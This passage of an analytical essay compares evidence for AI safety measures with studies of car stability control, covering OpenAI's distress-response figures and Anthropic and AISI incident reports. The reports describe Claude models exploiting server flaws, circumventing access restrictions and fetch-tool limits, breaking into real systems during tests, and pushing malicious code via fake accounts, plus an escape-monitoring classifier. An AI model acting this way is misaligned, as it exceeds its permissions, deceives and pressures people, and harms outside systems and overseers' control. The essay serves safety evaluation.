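| Real conversations, before and after the changes | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
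| Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The new model does better on all nine figures. The clinicians' figures are the lowest in every column, but they use a different baseline, GPT-4o, which is older than the previous GPT-5.

Disagreement among the clinicians may also have made the effect look smaller. Pairs of them agreed on 71 to 77 percent of replies. Suppose, for example, they judged 40 percent of the old model's replies undesirable and 24 percent of the new one's, a reduction of 40 percent. If each clinician had misjudged 15 percent of replies at random, two of them would agree about 75 percent of the time. The true shares would then be about 36 and 13 percent, a reduction of 64 percent. Police mistakes about who caused a crash can hide part of ESC's benefit in the same way.

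The estimates from real traffic have other problems. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about 0.01 percent of messages. If a detector found 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, then in a million messages it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

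False alarms do little to distort the comparison if ChatGPT handles them well both before and after the update. The conversations the detector misses are more worrying, because ChatGPT may well miss distress that is too subtle for the detector. The estimate could therefore leave out the conversations in which the update helps least.

OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to judge its replies, so the model could have scored better without helping people more. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this, but the clinicians came from OpenAI's own network, and some members of that network had written example answers for the training. None of the figures measures whether fewer users came to harm, so they are more like ESC data on losses of control than data on crashes.

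Several safeguards also arrived at nearly the same time, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. OpenAI announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls. By the end of that month it was testing the rerouting, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The figures for real traffic use the GPT-5 version of 15 August as their baseline, and OpenAI attributes the self-harm result to both the improved model and additional safeguards. It was similarly hard to isolate the effect of ESC in vehicles that gained it together with rollover curtains.

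OpenAI could have separated the effects of the changes by giving each one to a random half of users first. Failing that, it could have tracked unrelated errors, such as arithmetic mistakes. A large drop in those too would suggest that something other than the new safeguards was improving the replies.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported internal tests of "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and without them. This is evidence that the feature does not make ordinary conversations worse, but not that it prevents harm.

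### What the incident records contain

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of failure by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

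Some cases involved websites run by American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It withheld details partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

A company that publishes its own failures deserves credit, and the list helps other developers know what to look for. But like the state incident reports, the list contains only failures, so it cannot show whether a safety method works.

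Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth only after noticing that the search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

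Police could not search car journeys the way these transcripts were searched, but the incident rate still depends heavily on which transcripts count as exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate is more informative about tests in which a model might have reached the internet, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work.

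Finding the same four incidents again is also weak evidence that the second scan was thorough. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and they may all miss the same problems.

These incidents cannot test the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, because the company had switched off its cyber safeguards for the tests.

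Rates from routine monitoring are more promising. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that under 0.01 percent of replies involved getting around restrictions and under 0.0002 percent involved clear dishonesty. To show that a safety method had lowered these rates, Anthropic would need to measure them in the same way, on similar work, for a model without the method.

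### Outside investigators and what they could see

The UK government detected another incident itself. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, again without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the 95 percent interval is about 11 to 35 percent.

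Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise in a simulation for AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. In its own study of the earlier break-ins, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked.

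These results suggest that a model's stated belief that nothing in the test is real does not fully explain its behaviour. AISI therefore recommends treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was improved training or greater awareness of being tested. The disagreement resembles the one over whether ESC or careful drivers prevented the crashes. Rerunning the exercise cannot easily settle the AI dispute, because a newer model may recognise the exercise.

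Outside reviewers often depend on the developer for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the research group METR, using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted passages but did neither. METR expects better access in future. Farmer and Tingvall also reviewed Dang's work on ESC at the invitation of the agency that produced it, but anyone who doubted their reviews could check the national crash files.

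### Why developers adopted these methods

Anthropic tested its weapons filter before relying on it. Sharma and colleagues developed the filter to meet commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, rather than in response to measured harm. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including filters of this kind, with Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them.

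Adopting a filter meant to prevent weapons attacks before there is field evidence is easier to justify than it was for ESC. Car crashes happened every day, so it was possible to wait for data on them, but it would be absurd to wait for enough weapons attacks to measure how well a filter prevents them.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, refusals and roughly 23 percent extra computation also limited how widely Anthropic could use the first version of its filter. The final version needs less than a fortieth of the filtering computation of their first combined design and flags far fewer exchanges. ESC also spread more easily where it was cheap to add.

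OpenAI decided to add safeguards for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT before it published measurements of the results. It announced the safeguards in early September 2025, explaining that it had seen people turn to ChatGPT in their most difficult moments. It released the improved model in early October and published the results at the end of that month. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that summer. OpenAI may well have had internal results before October, but the published ones cannot have prompted the announcement.

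Incidents were the clearest cause of some later changes. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July 2026. By 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had deployed a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found that models had exploited several faults in the sandbox settings but had not compromised outside systems.

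Mercedes-Benz likewise made ESC standard on the A-Class in response to an incident rather than a crash study. That decision turned out well, but anti-lock brakes had also seemed an obvious improvement. Anthropic's new classifier may be as sensible as ESC. Its logs could eventually show how many escapes it stops, how many it misses and how often it interrupts legitimate work.
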